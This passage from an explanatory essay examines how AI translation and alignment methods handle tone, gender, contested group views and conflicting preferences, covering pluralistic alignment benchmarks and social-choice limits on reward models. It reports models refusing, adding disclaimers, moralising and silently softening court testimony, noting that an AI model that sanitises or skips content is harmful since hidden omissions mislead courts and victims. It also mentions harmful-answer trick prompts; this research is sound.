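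Their measure, style alignment, is the correlation between the scores of the original texts and the scores of their translations:

A = r(C₁(x), C₂(T(x)))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the scoring models for the two languages, and T(x) is the translation of text x. A is close to 1 if the politest originals become the politest translations. Google Translate had the highest average of the six systems tested, at 0.58.

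Havaldar and colleagues compared messages that Wikipedia editors wrote to each other in three languages with English messages translated into those languages. The translations clustered in the middle of the scale.

| Language | Standard deviation of politeness, native texts | Standard deviation of politeness, translations |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

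Very rude and very polite messages appeared in the native texts but were rare in the translations. Some of the difference may come from the English originals, since the translations and the native texts are different messages. That probably doesn't fully explain the result in Japanese, where the range of politeness in the translations is less than half that in the native texts.

Developers need both measures, because a correlation doesn't show when translation compresses scores uniformly. If three messages score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and their translations score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the correlation is 1 even though the spread has halved. Standard quality scores help even less, since across the six systems they had either a negative correlation with style alignment or no statistically significant one.

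Asking the model to preserve the style raised average alignment for politeness from 0.53 to 0.60. Havaldar and colleagues raised it to 0.70 by also showing the model five texts that native speakers had written at the right level of politeness. Translations into Japanese improved most, from 0.39 to 0.70.

Preserving tone can require changing the words. An American student who calls her professor by his first name may mean to be friendly, but a Japanese reader may find it slightly rude. A neutral translation could make the court's witness sound indifferent when he is frightened, and a literal one could make him sound insolent when he means to be respectful. Jurors may judge his honesty by how he sounds.

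### When the source doesn't state a gender

Turkish and Finnish each use one pronoun for both "he" and "she" (*o* and *hän*). A translator into English often has to choose between them, and a model that chooses by stereotype adds a claim the speaker never made. Removing bias and translating faithfully both require the model not to guess the person's gender.

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, built 3,950 test cases in six languages without grammatical gender. Every system tended to use masculine pronouns where stereotypes could influence the choice. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. GPT-4 worked out gender from clues with about 89% accuracy, but it rarely stayed neutral when there were none.

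Zahraei and Emami then trained an older translation model on their examples, which raised its accuracy on the test set to 87.6%, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. Part of that gain may come from the model learning their convention of using the pronoun "one" when gender is unknown. This convention produces sentences such as "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy", which are accurate but odd. The model's general translation quality also fell slightly after the training.

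Translating from English into a language with more grammatical gender creates the same problem with nouns. "Pensioners" becomes masculine *pensionati* in Italian unless the translator finds another phrase, such as *persone pensionate* ("retired people"). In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested five models on sentences from the European Parliament, half of which stated a gender. The models could recognise when neutral wording was appropriate but did not reliably produce it. Three professionals who neutralised the same sentences produced identical versions in fewer than 15% of cases, which suggests that the task is hard for people too, or at least that there are many ways to do it.

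Debiasing can also replace one guess with another. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, sampled 128 translations of each sentence and measured how much they varied. One of their measures, gender entropy, is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of translations with each gender. It is highest when masculine and feminine forms are equally common and zero when every translation has the same gender, whichever gender that is.

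The original English-to-Ukrainian system produced only masculine nouns when it translated a sentence that referred to a mechanic as "they". After debiasing, every translation contained a feminine noun. The same debiasing improved the translations when the sentence referred to the mechanic as "she", raising the number of feminine translations from 72 of 128 to all 128. In Spanish, French and Russian, the debiased systems still translated the "they" mechanic as a man.

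This is only one sentence, and the debiased Ukrainian system did not overproduce feminine forms in general. But a test that rewarded every additional feminine noun would count the change in the "they" sentence as progress, even though the system had only replaced a male mechanic with a female one. The system should instead offer both forms, use a neutral phrase, or ask the user which gender is meant.

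### When the speaker chose the form

If the source states a gender, the translator has to keep it. Limisiewicz and colleagues designed a method of debiasing for this purpose, which they describe in *Dual Debiasing* (2025). A model that continues "The salesperson laughed because" should not favour "he" over "she", but one that continues "The king laughed because" should. Their method works in three steps:

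1. They give the model sentences about 219 stereotyped professions, and others about 13 pairs such as king and queen, and record the internal activity that each produces.
2. They identify patterns in this activity that go with stereotypes, and check which of them also carry factual gender.
3. They edit the model's parameters to erase the stereotype patterns, but spare the few that matter most for factual gender.

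They measure the effect on English with the equation *y* = *a*ₛ*x*ₛ + *a*f*x*f + *b*₀, where *y* is the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". The scores *x*ₛ and *x*f rate how male a word is by stereotype and by definition, and the coefficients *a*ₛ and *a*f show how strongly each score affects the model's prediction. In Llama 2 13B, ordinary debiasing cut the stereotype coefficient from 0.244 to 0.098, but also cut the factual one from 0.322 to 0.159. Dual debiasing left them at 0.119 and 0.206, so it kept more of the factual gender but also slightly more of the stereotype.

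"Keeps factual gender" is therefore a relative description. Results for a translation model also varied by language. The table shows two gaps in how accurately the model conveyed the gender of people in English sentences. The stereotype gap is the difference in accuracy between people in jobs typical of their gender and people in atypical ones.

| Version of the model | German: stereotype gap | German: gap between men and women | Czech: stereotype gap | Czech: gap between men and women |
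|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary debiasing | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Dual debiasing | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |

Dual debiasing reduced the influence of stereotypes in both German and Czech. It did not disadvantage women in German, but in Czech it made the model much less accurate for women than for men. A setting that preserved more factual gender information narrowed the Czech accuracy gap to 7.2 but lost about half of the improvement on stereotypes.

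Even if this method worked perfectly, it would not settle how to translate gendered language that is part of a speaker's message. Suppose a pastor writes that a husband should lead his wife. Translating this as "partners should guide each other" makes it inoffensive by removing his claim that the husband should lead. Readers who agree with him no longer get the teaching they wanted to read, and women in his congregation who reject it can't use the translation as evidence of what he teaches.

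It can be hard to tell whether a speaker chose a form or the grammar required it. A Spanish speaker who says *los ciudadanos* for a mixed crowd of citizens is using the ordinary masculine plural, and "citizens" is a fair translation. Adding feminine forms can also be disrespectful. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that Russian has a feminine word for a doctor, *врачиха*, which is considered rude, so people often use the masculine noun for a woman. A model that always used feminine forms would insult her, but avoiding them entirely would hide the insult when a speaker intended it.

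### One political word in a recipe

Models also fill in details that a request leaves out. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into a language identified only by a word such as "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The recipes were in English, but each request was in one of 17 languages, from which a model could infer whose enemy was meant.

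Across the 15,680 responses, the models often guessed the target language. All eight produced Russian translations in reply to requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani. They also produced Arabic translations for Hebrew requests and Lao translations for Thai ones. Russian was the most common target other than English for almost every combination of model and word. The models' behaviour depended on the word. Mistral Large translated into Russian for Spanish and Portuguese requests that used the word "aggressor", but almost stopped translating when the word was "coloniser". The models differed least from one another when the word was "neighbour".

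A Ukrainian who asks for the aggressor's language very likely means Russian, so some of these guesses may be correct. The larger problem is that many models' answers gave no sign that they involved a political judgment. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced clarifying questions most often, which seems the right response to a request that can't be fulfilled without taking a side.

The study is less conclusive than its size suggests, because it ran each of its 1,568 combinations of prompt and model ten times at a setting that makes output nearly identical. Gorovaia and colleagues present the patterns as descriptive, and few people request a recipe this way. But translators do meet similar gaps in real work, such as when a town has a different name on each side of a disputed border.

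### Four versions of one statement

Suppose the court's witness says that the defendant called a neighbour an ethnic slur and then hit him. A translation system could handle the sentence in four ways.

| Version | What the court reads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "He called my neighbour a …", with the nearest English slur | The evidence of motive survives. The victim has to hear the word again, and an English word that is too strong would be unfair to the defendant. |
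| Softened | "He insulted my neighbour and hit him." | The sentence looks complete, so nobody knows to ask what the insult was. |
| Exact with a note | The exact version, and a separate note that gives the original word and explains how offensive it is | Both sides can dispute the choice of word. The note takes time, and a badly written one could influence the jury. |
| Refused | A message that the text breaks the rules, or nothing | The court can call a human interpreter if it notices the gap. |

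The softened version is the worst for a court, worse even than an open refusal, because it hides that anything is missing. A refusal is nearly as bad if the software just moves on to the next sentence. Tekgürler warns that this can easily happen in a long document, and that the missing sentences may be the ones a victim of violence most needed others to read. A court could guard against skipped sentences by having the software number every sentence and list those it did not translate.

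Softening is harder to test for than refusals or disclaimers. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) defines four faults in a model's handling of court texts: refusing, adding a disclaimer, moralising and sanitising, which is a form of softening. It uses refusals and disclaimers as its main measures. Three judges agreed almost perfectly on which translations were refusals and fairly well on which had disclaimers. A judge has to compare a translation closely with the original to recognise that it has been sanitised.

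An exact translation is enough when English has a slur of about the same force. When it doesn't, a translator's note is worth adding. The note should explain the word, for instance by saying that people in the region use it for a particular minority and that it is stronger than "foreigner". A warning that the content is disturbing would not help the jury understand what the defendant said. Because interpreters' codes forbid additions, the note must also be separate from the testimony and carry the translator's name.

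The victim's distress is a reason to limit who reads the exact version. The court could use that version at the trial and print "[ethnic slur]" in any copy for the public. Readers of the public copy would still know that the defendant used an ethnic slur and that someone had removed it.

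## Three kinds of pluralism an AI system can aim at

A court interpreter has to be faithful to one witness, whereas a model that describes a population has to deal with many people who disagree. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build AI systems that serve people with different values, instead of an average person who may not exist. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave the field its usual definitions of three aims:

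- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to question *x*, the model's output is *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model takes on a requested view. If the user specifies an attribute *a*, such as a value, a school of thought or a group, the output *M*(*x*, *a*) is consistent with *a*.
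- A distributionally pluralistic model varies its answers as a population does. It gives each answer *y* with a probability equal to the share of population *G* who would give it.

Suppose a pollster asks a country's adults whether gay people should be allowed to teach in schools, and 70% say yes, 25% say yes as long as the teachers never mention a partner in class, and 5% say no.

| Aim | What the model outputs |
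|---|---|
| Overton | One reply that describes the first two answers, and the third if it counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | A reply that takes whichever position the user requests, such as the case against gay teachers |
| Distributional | One answer per reply. Over 100 separate conversations, about 70 replies say yes, 25 add the condition and 5 say no |

### What happens to the contested view

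Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They do not specify how large a share of the population must agree, so 5% may or may not be enough. They also let developers add restrictions such as safety rules, which could exclude a view even if 70% of people held it. An Overton-pluralistic model can therefore meet the definition while omitting a view that a user wants it to represent.

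Steerable pluralism allows the view when a user requests it, which is what the teacher with the segregationist chatbot needs. Developers then have to decide which views users may request, rather than which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of something developers may want to rule out. Steering by a broad attribute such as "evangelical" also risks hiding differences within the group.

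Distributional pluralism does not filter out prejudice, so the model expresses it as often as the population does. This is what a pollster wants from simulated respondents, but it would be strange for a chatbot speaking in its own voice. If 5% of the population believed that gay people should not teach, a chatbot asked about gay teachers by a million people would give that view to about 50,000 of them, with no sign that it was a minority opinion.

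Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a window of reasonable answers might limit the harm. If a developer removed the third answer and rescaled the others, the model would say yes 74% of the time and add the condition 26% of the time. The total variation distance from the real population would be only 0.05, even though the model would never give the answer of people who oppose gay teachers. If the shares were reversed and 70% of the community opposed gay teachers, the same filter would produce a distance of 0.70.

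### Why one reply can't satisfy all three

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the same several answers every time, while a distributionally pluralistic one gives a single answer that changes between conversations. A model that begins every reply with "some people think" doesn't match the people in a survey, hardly any of whom would answer that way. A steered reply has to speak for the requested view, so it can't give equal room to the others. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all their definitions.

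A reply can get close to two of the aims by stating what share of people hold each view, as in "70% say yes, 25% say yes with a condition and 5% say no". This covers every view and shows how common each one is. It doesn't meet the formal definition of distributional pluralism, because the model is estimating the population's answers instead of emulating them. Still, most users who ask what people think would probably prefer it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar to remedy false balance, where listing views makes a rare one look as common as a popular one.

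A product can also pursue different aims in different settings. In its default voice, it can describe several views and the share of people who hold each. In a persona, it can speak for one of those views, and across 300 simulated respondents, it can match the distribution of views in a population. A good result in one setting is only weak evidence of good results in the others, as the gap between estimation and emulation showed.

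This distinction may explain some of the loss of variety after post-training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examines answers to open-ended questions and attributes most of the apparent loss to two changes. Post-trained models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they write longer replies that each combine several answers a base model would have given separately. These changes help a user who reads one reply, but not the pollster, whose simulated respondents should each answer as one person.

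Over many outputs, a model can do well at both covering the topics people raise and matching how often they raise them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote reviews as a range of personas, it covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised and came closest to the human proportions. Personas worked better than raising the temperature for every model in the study. Coverage of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of topics that appear together in a review, was considerably lower. Results could be worse in a test on prejudice, because few opinions about novels trigger a model's safety training.

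### Whose judgments count

Suppose 5% of the country but 60% of community A say that gay people should not teach. The view is barely inside the country's Overton window, if at all. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the term "human reference" for the people whose judgments define success. It argues that a claim about pluralism means little unless it specifies the human reference, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

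A good match with one reference can hide errors when the output is compared with another, as in the earlier example where the errors for two communities cancelled out. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. An answer is chosen by 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and a model reverses the two figures. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

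They also propose testing whether steering helps by measuring how far the model's default answers are from the group's real ones, then subtracting the distance after steering. A positive result means that steering helped. Suppose a model's default answers show 50% support for same-sex marriage, and telling it to answer as white evangelicals lowers this to 10%. The group's true figure is 37%, so the error grows from 13 points to 27, and the result is −14. The model moved in the right direction but went too far. Several studies of simulated respondents found the same kind of exaggeration.

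Many papers don't get as far as this kind of test. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both an aim and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some covered more than one combination of aim and reference, so there are 38 entries in total.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
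| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Wu and Bodhwani found no study that met their criteria and tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup (the zeros in the top row). They warn that the counts describe their own search, which had no second independent coder, and don't prove that no such work exists.

### How many viewpoints models cover

Tests against a whole population suggest that a typical reply leaves out more viewpoints than it includes. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,209 Americans write down their views on contested questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the reply an average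 of at least 4 out of 5. Its coverage score is

Coverage = (number of viewpoints covered) / (number of viewpoints found)

Across 60 questions, the eight models' average scores for covering viewpoints ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the models represented it. However, all the participants were American, and newer models have since replaced all eight.

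People who hold a view judge how well a reply represents it, so this test is more likely to detect softening than one that relies on another model. If a reply turned opposition to gay teachers into "concerns about the curriculum", people who hold that view would probably rate it low. But each participant answered only three of the 60 questions, so each question had about 60 participants, and a viewpoint with 5% support would have about three raters.

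Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by its share of the population. On gun control they found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the case for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them. In the example of gay teachers, a reply that omits the 5% scores 0.67 without weights and 0.95 with them. The weighted score falls only slightly when a reply omits a small minority's view, so a developer who optimises for it has little reason to include that view.

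A model can also cover many political viewpoints and still be slanted. On the benchmark's political questions, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints, but an earlier study that used the same questions ranked it the second most slanted model. The correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41. With 15 political questions and eight models, this is weak evidence of a trade-off, but it shows that a test of slant can't replace a test of coverage.

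A model can raise its coverage score by listing views that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani would also measure validity, the share of a model's listed views that real people support. A model that lists 12 views, including the only three that people hold, has perfect coverage but a validity of 0.25. This is a realistic worry, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contains. Existing measures of Overton pluralism also don't identify which topics a model leaves out, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026). A model can score 0.67 whether it omits a cruel opinion or the view of the people targeted by that opinion.

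Coverage also depends on what the user has already said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split online comments into separate claims and checked how many a model's reply included. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. A member of community A who tells the model they oppose gay teachers may therefore hear less about the members who disagree.

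The comments came from about 1,200 discussions on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. In the published peer reviews, Mundada and colleagues agreed to treat their results as specific to that platform. One reviewer also objected that the method mostly treats rare and popular opinions alike, and noted that the models were bad at ranking opinions by popularity. If models are generally bad at this, a model that states what share of people hold each opinion should take the figures from a survey instead of guessing.

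### Training a model to show more views

Developers can also train for coverage directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) first had small models imitate replies that list several perspectives and then summarise them. They then used reinforcement learning, with an automatic score instead of human evaluators. Most of the score came from the share of reference perspectives that a reply matched. Each perspective in the reply could match only one reference, so a vague sentence couldn't count several times. A smaller part of the score rewarded perspectives that differed from one another. Without that part, the model's replies kept getting longer, apparently because padding raised the chance of a match.

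The table shows results on two tests. In the researchers' own test, another model judged how well each reply supported the reference perspectives. The other test is an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. *Modular Pluralism* is an earlier system in which a general model combines comments from several smaller models, each trained on a different community's text.

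| System | Own test (0–100) | Adapted benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| *Modular Pluralism* (2024) | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training clearly helped the small model. But its lead over the much larger GPT-5.4 disappeared on the adapted benchmark, so part of that lead probably came from learning the style of the researchers' own data.

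The reference perspectives are a more serious weakness. A language model wrote them and people then reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues warn that they may favour the values of majority groups. If the perspectives leave out an unpopular opinion, training doesn't reward the new model for including it. The training could therefore teach a model to present many views but still omit the contested one. *Modular Pluralism* has a similar limit, because changing the weights given to its smaller models can't add the views of a community that none of them represents.

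### Does a matched distribution only look neutral?

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that a model that exactly reproduces a population's opinions is neutral only in appearance. Somebody has to choose the population, and inequality shapes both the opinions people hold and whose opinions get recorded. A model that copies those opinions may therefore reproduce old exclusions. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that some people in any area of social life have more power than others to define which views are legitimate.

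Suppose 37 of a community's 100 members support same-sex marriage, and ten of those supporters leave because of how other members treat gay relatives. Support falls to 27 out of 90, or 30%. A model that reports 30% is right about the remaining members, but the figure is partly the result of prejudice driving supporters away, and a reader could mistake it for the freely held opinion of everyone who grew up there.

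Ratto and colleagues propose showing which populations and data are behind an output, and weighting positions by expertise and equity as well as by how common they are. Showing the sources seems right in every case, but reweighting changes what the figure means. If a developer counts the 27 supporters twice to make up for their lack of power, reported support rises to 46% (54 out of 117). That might be a fairer basis for a decision, but it isn't the share of members in support. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whether they are estimating a population's views or deliberately transforming them, which would let a pollster report 30% and a mediator use 46% without misleading anyone.

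Ratto and colleagues also criticize the other two aims. They object that a list of reasonable views separates each view from the social position that produced it, and that steering treats values as settings to adjust when people may still need to negotiate them. They propose that models speak from defined roles, such as a clinician or a patient advocate, with those roles answering one another. But they too would keep a filter, because they think harmful or oppressive perspectives need not take part as equals. Their paper is a design proposal, and they leave testing to future work.

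### What the evidence shows for minority communities

There is little direct evidence that any of these methods makes portrayals of minority communities more faithful. One of the few clear gains is the earlier finding that personas with names instead of racial labels usually came closer to Black participants' own answers. The 14 subgroup entries in Wu and Bodhwani's table show that researchers have tested models against particular groups, but not that the models did well or that the groups were large enough to measure. The table has no subgroup entries for Overton pluralism. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that their automated judge predicted people's ratings about equally well across ethnic groups, which is reassuring about the judge but doesn't show that the models represented those groups well.

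Small samples make improvement hard to prove. A survey of 1,000 people includes about 20 members of a community that makes up 2% of the population. If 37% of that community hold a view, the margin of error is about 21 points either way. Even if a method halved a model's error for the community, from 20 points to 10, a researcher with this survey couldn't distinguish the improvement from chance.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest a benchmark in which researchers would put the same contested question to several well-sampled groups, collect the views held in each group, and ask each group which of those views are relevant or defensible. A model would get no credit for a stereotyped opinion unless respondents from the group supported it. For the question about gay teachers, the researchers would need to recruit enough gay members of community A to report their answers separately, and some may be afraid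 to take part.

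## Combining the claims of several groups

Even with good data on every group, a developer still has to decide what one model does when groups want different things. Suppose 60% of raters want a model to state community A's view of gay teachers frankly, and 40% want it to soften the view. Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's rankings into one decision, so it can show what decision a given rule would produce here. It can't show which portrayal is accurate, because the share of A that holds the view doesn't depend on how the raters vote.

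### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is simple with two options but can fail with three. Suppose a court interpreter, a gay member of group A, and one of the group's leaders each rank three ways to handle a hostile remark.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Frank | Refusal | Softened |
| Gay member | Refusal | Softened | Frank |
| Leader | Softened | Frank | Refusal |

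The interpreter prefers a visible gap to a hidden change. The gay member doesn't want to hear the remark again, and the leader wants A's view to appear, preferably in polite words. Two of the three prefer a frank version to a refusal, two prefer a refusal to a softened version, and two prefer a softened version to a frank one, so whichever option the model uses, a majority would prefer another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have trouble too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

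- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The first condition is the easiest to relax. Suppose everyone places the options on the same line, from frank to softened to refusal, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The interpreter doesn't fit this pattern, because he prefers both ends of the line to the middle. His ranking makes sense in court, so a developer can't assume that rankings like his are rare.

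The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, matters most here because common training methods violate it. Critics think it excludes useful information. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000, where the condition would require comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush without considering what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

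Developers can also ask raters for more than a ranking, such as a grade of good, acceptable or terrible for each answer. Ranking the answers by their median grade then satisfies versions of all five conditions. But if 60 raters call the frank answer good and 40 call it terrible, its median grade is good, and the strength of the 40 raters' objection makes no difference. Grades also have to mean the same thing to everyone. If one group calls every slight terrible and another uses the word only for threats, a result closely related to Arrow's applies. Maximum equal approval has the same problem because it also relies on ratings.

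### How a softened answer can beat the majority's choice

Suppose the 60 raters rank the frank answer first, the softened one second and the refusal last, while the other 40 rank the softened answer first, the refusal second and the frank answer last. The frank answer beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40. The Borda count, a voting rule, instead gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place.

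| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Softened | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Refusal | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The softened answer wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last. If raters never saw the refusal, only two answers would remain, so the Borda count would match a majority vote and the frank answer would win. Including the refusal therefore changes the winner, even though nobody ranks the refusal first.

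Adding a fourth answer can change the result back. Suppose raters also see a second frank answer, slightly worse written, which everyone ranks just below the first. If a first place earns three points, a second two and a third one, the better frank answer now gets 220 points and the softened one 180. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this weakness to near copies, or clones, among the voting problems that alignment methods inherit. So whoever picks the answers that raters compare has a lot of influence over the result, perhaps without realising it.

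This matters because ordinary preference training can behave like a Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A reward model learns a score *u* for each answer from raters' choices between pairs. It assumes that a rater chooses answer *a* over answer *b* with probability

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

This formula assumes that one set of scores lies behind everybody's choices. If raters from different groups disagree and the reward model can't see who made each comparison, the rater's group is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. They proved that the learned scores then put the answers in the same order as

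BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*a*, *b*)

where *n* is the number of answers and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*. Frank wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, which adds up to 1.2. Softened wins 40% against frank and 100% against refusal, which adds up to 1.4. A model that developers train to maximise this score will soften A's view, even though most raters wanted it stated frankly. In the earlier example of preference training, softening came from evaluators who preferred milder replies. Here it happens although most of them don't.

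The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training only roughly meets these conditions. For example, if a model rarely refuses, raters will rarely see a refusal, and the result will move towards the majority's choice.

In the example, the Borda count happens to help the 40 raters who object to frankness, but it doesn't reliably protect minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but much worse for the poorer ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of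 each answer from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater.

Raters also have a reason to lie. If 21 of the 60 pretend to prefer a refusal to the softened answer, the softened answer falls to 119 points and the frank answer wins with 120. The other 40 can't respond by ranking the frank answer lower, because they already rank it last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. In their dataset, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, a conflict similar to the one between portraying a view exactly and avoiding harm. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness and 77% when it covered only harmlessness. The share was 53% when the data covered both. The method therefore detected the disagreement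 without data on which raters had judged what.

They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a model trained the ordinary way on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best version using the cautious scoring. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. For portrayals of groups, however, this caution would probably increase softening, because a frank answer that 40% of raters dislike has a very low bottom score. Detecting the disagreement and then finding out who disagrees seems more useful.

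### Testing reward models against voting conditions

Other researchers test reward models against conditions like Arrow's. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its measured features. They find that even an optimally trained linear reward can score one answer above another that every rater prefers, and that it can also contradict a majority's preference.

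They also gave a rule that avoids both faults, based on Copeland's voting method, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, it picks frank, which beats both rivals. A developer who adopts the rule to respect majorities therefore gives up the compromise that the 40 preferred. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the drawbacks of imposing such conditions.

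*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness, as voters that compare answers. A developer could use "portray the group accurately" and "demean nobody" as voters. These two principles often produce different rankings of frank and softened answers, but an answer that is false and insulting violates both. If a linear reward can overrule a unanimous vote, a model could still give such an answer.

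### Giving each group control of its own portrayal

Instead of pooling votes, a developer could let each group decide how the model portrays it, but these decisions can conflict. The sentence "X believes that Y's way of life is wrong" portrays both X and Y. If X insists on keeping it and Y insists on removing it, no output can respect both decisions. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved more generally that a rule can respect everyone's rights only if those rights never conflict, no matter how people use them.

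In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that if at least two people each have the final say over a separate private matter, no rule can always respect both those rights and the group's unanimous preferences.

Dietrich and List extended the result to connected statements, which makes it well suited to portrayals. For example, each of two communities might decide whether a model quotes its own harsh remarks about the other.

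| | Quote A's remarks? | Quote B's remarks? | If A's remarks appear, should B's appear too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's answer | No | No | Yes |

Community A wants the model to quote both communities' remarks, so that A doesn't look like the only hostile side. Community B would rather the model quoted neither, but doesn't want to leave an attack unanswered. If the model follows each community's preference about its own remarks, it quotes only A, which is the one outcome both communities wanted to avoid.

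Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to two raters and a model that can call a political party fascist, deny that it is, or say that the matter is complicated. The theorem fits this case less well because the description of a party isn't either rater's private business. A community has a better claim to control its own portrayal, except when the portrayal is also about someone else.

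The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that individual rights can conflict even without a requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Suppose a model calls each of two churches, one of which broke away from the other, either "traditional" or "moderate", and each church has the right to choose its own label. The breakaway church wants the same label as its parent church, but the parent church wants a different one. Whichever labels the model uses, one church will want to change its own and have the right to do so.

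Gibbard's solution, which Karni discusses in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, is to make rights alienable. Dietrich and List describe an alienable right as one that holds only when it doesn't conflict with other rights or with unanimous judgments. In the quotation example, A would lose its right to be quoted if using it would produce the outcome both communities reject. This restores consistency, but A may feel that it no longer controls its portrayal.

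Some economists instead treat a right as the freedom to act, without control over the final outcome. On this view, X may publish its account of Y, and Y may publish a reply. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) discuss this approach in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* and point out that somebody must first decide which right takes priority. For example, if a smoker and a non-smoker share a public space with no agreed rule, somebody must choose between the right to smoke and the right to clean air. A developer must likewise decide whether X's claim to an accurate report or Y's claim not to be demeaned takes priority.

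In *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights*, the economist Peter Hammond concludes that a rule for making collective decisions can generally respect individual rights only if those rights apply to independent parts of the outcome and each person is indifferent to how others use theirs. A group is unlikely to be indifferent to what another group says about it.

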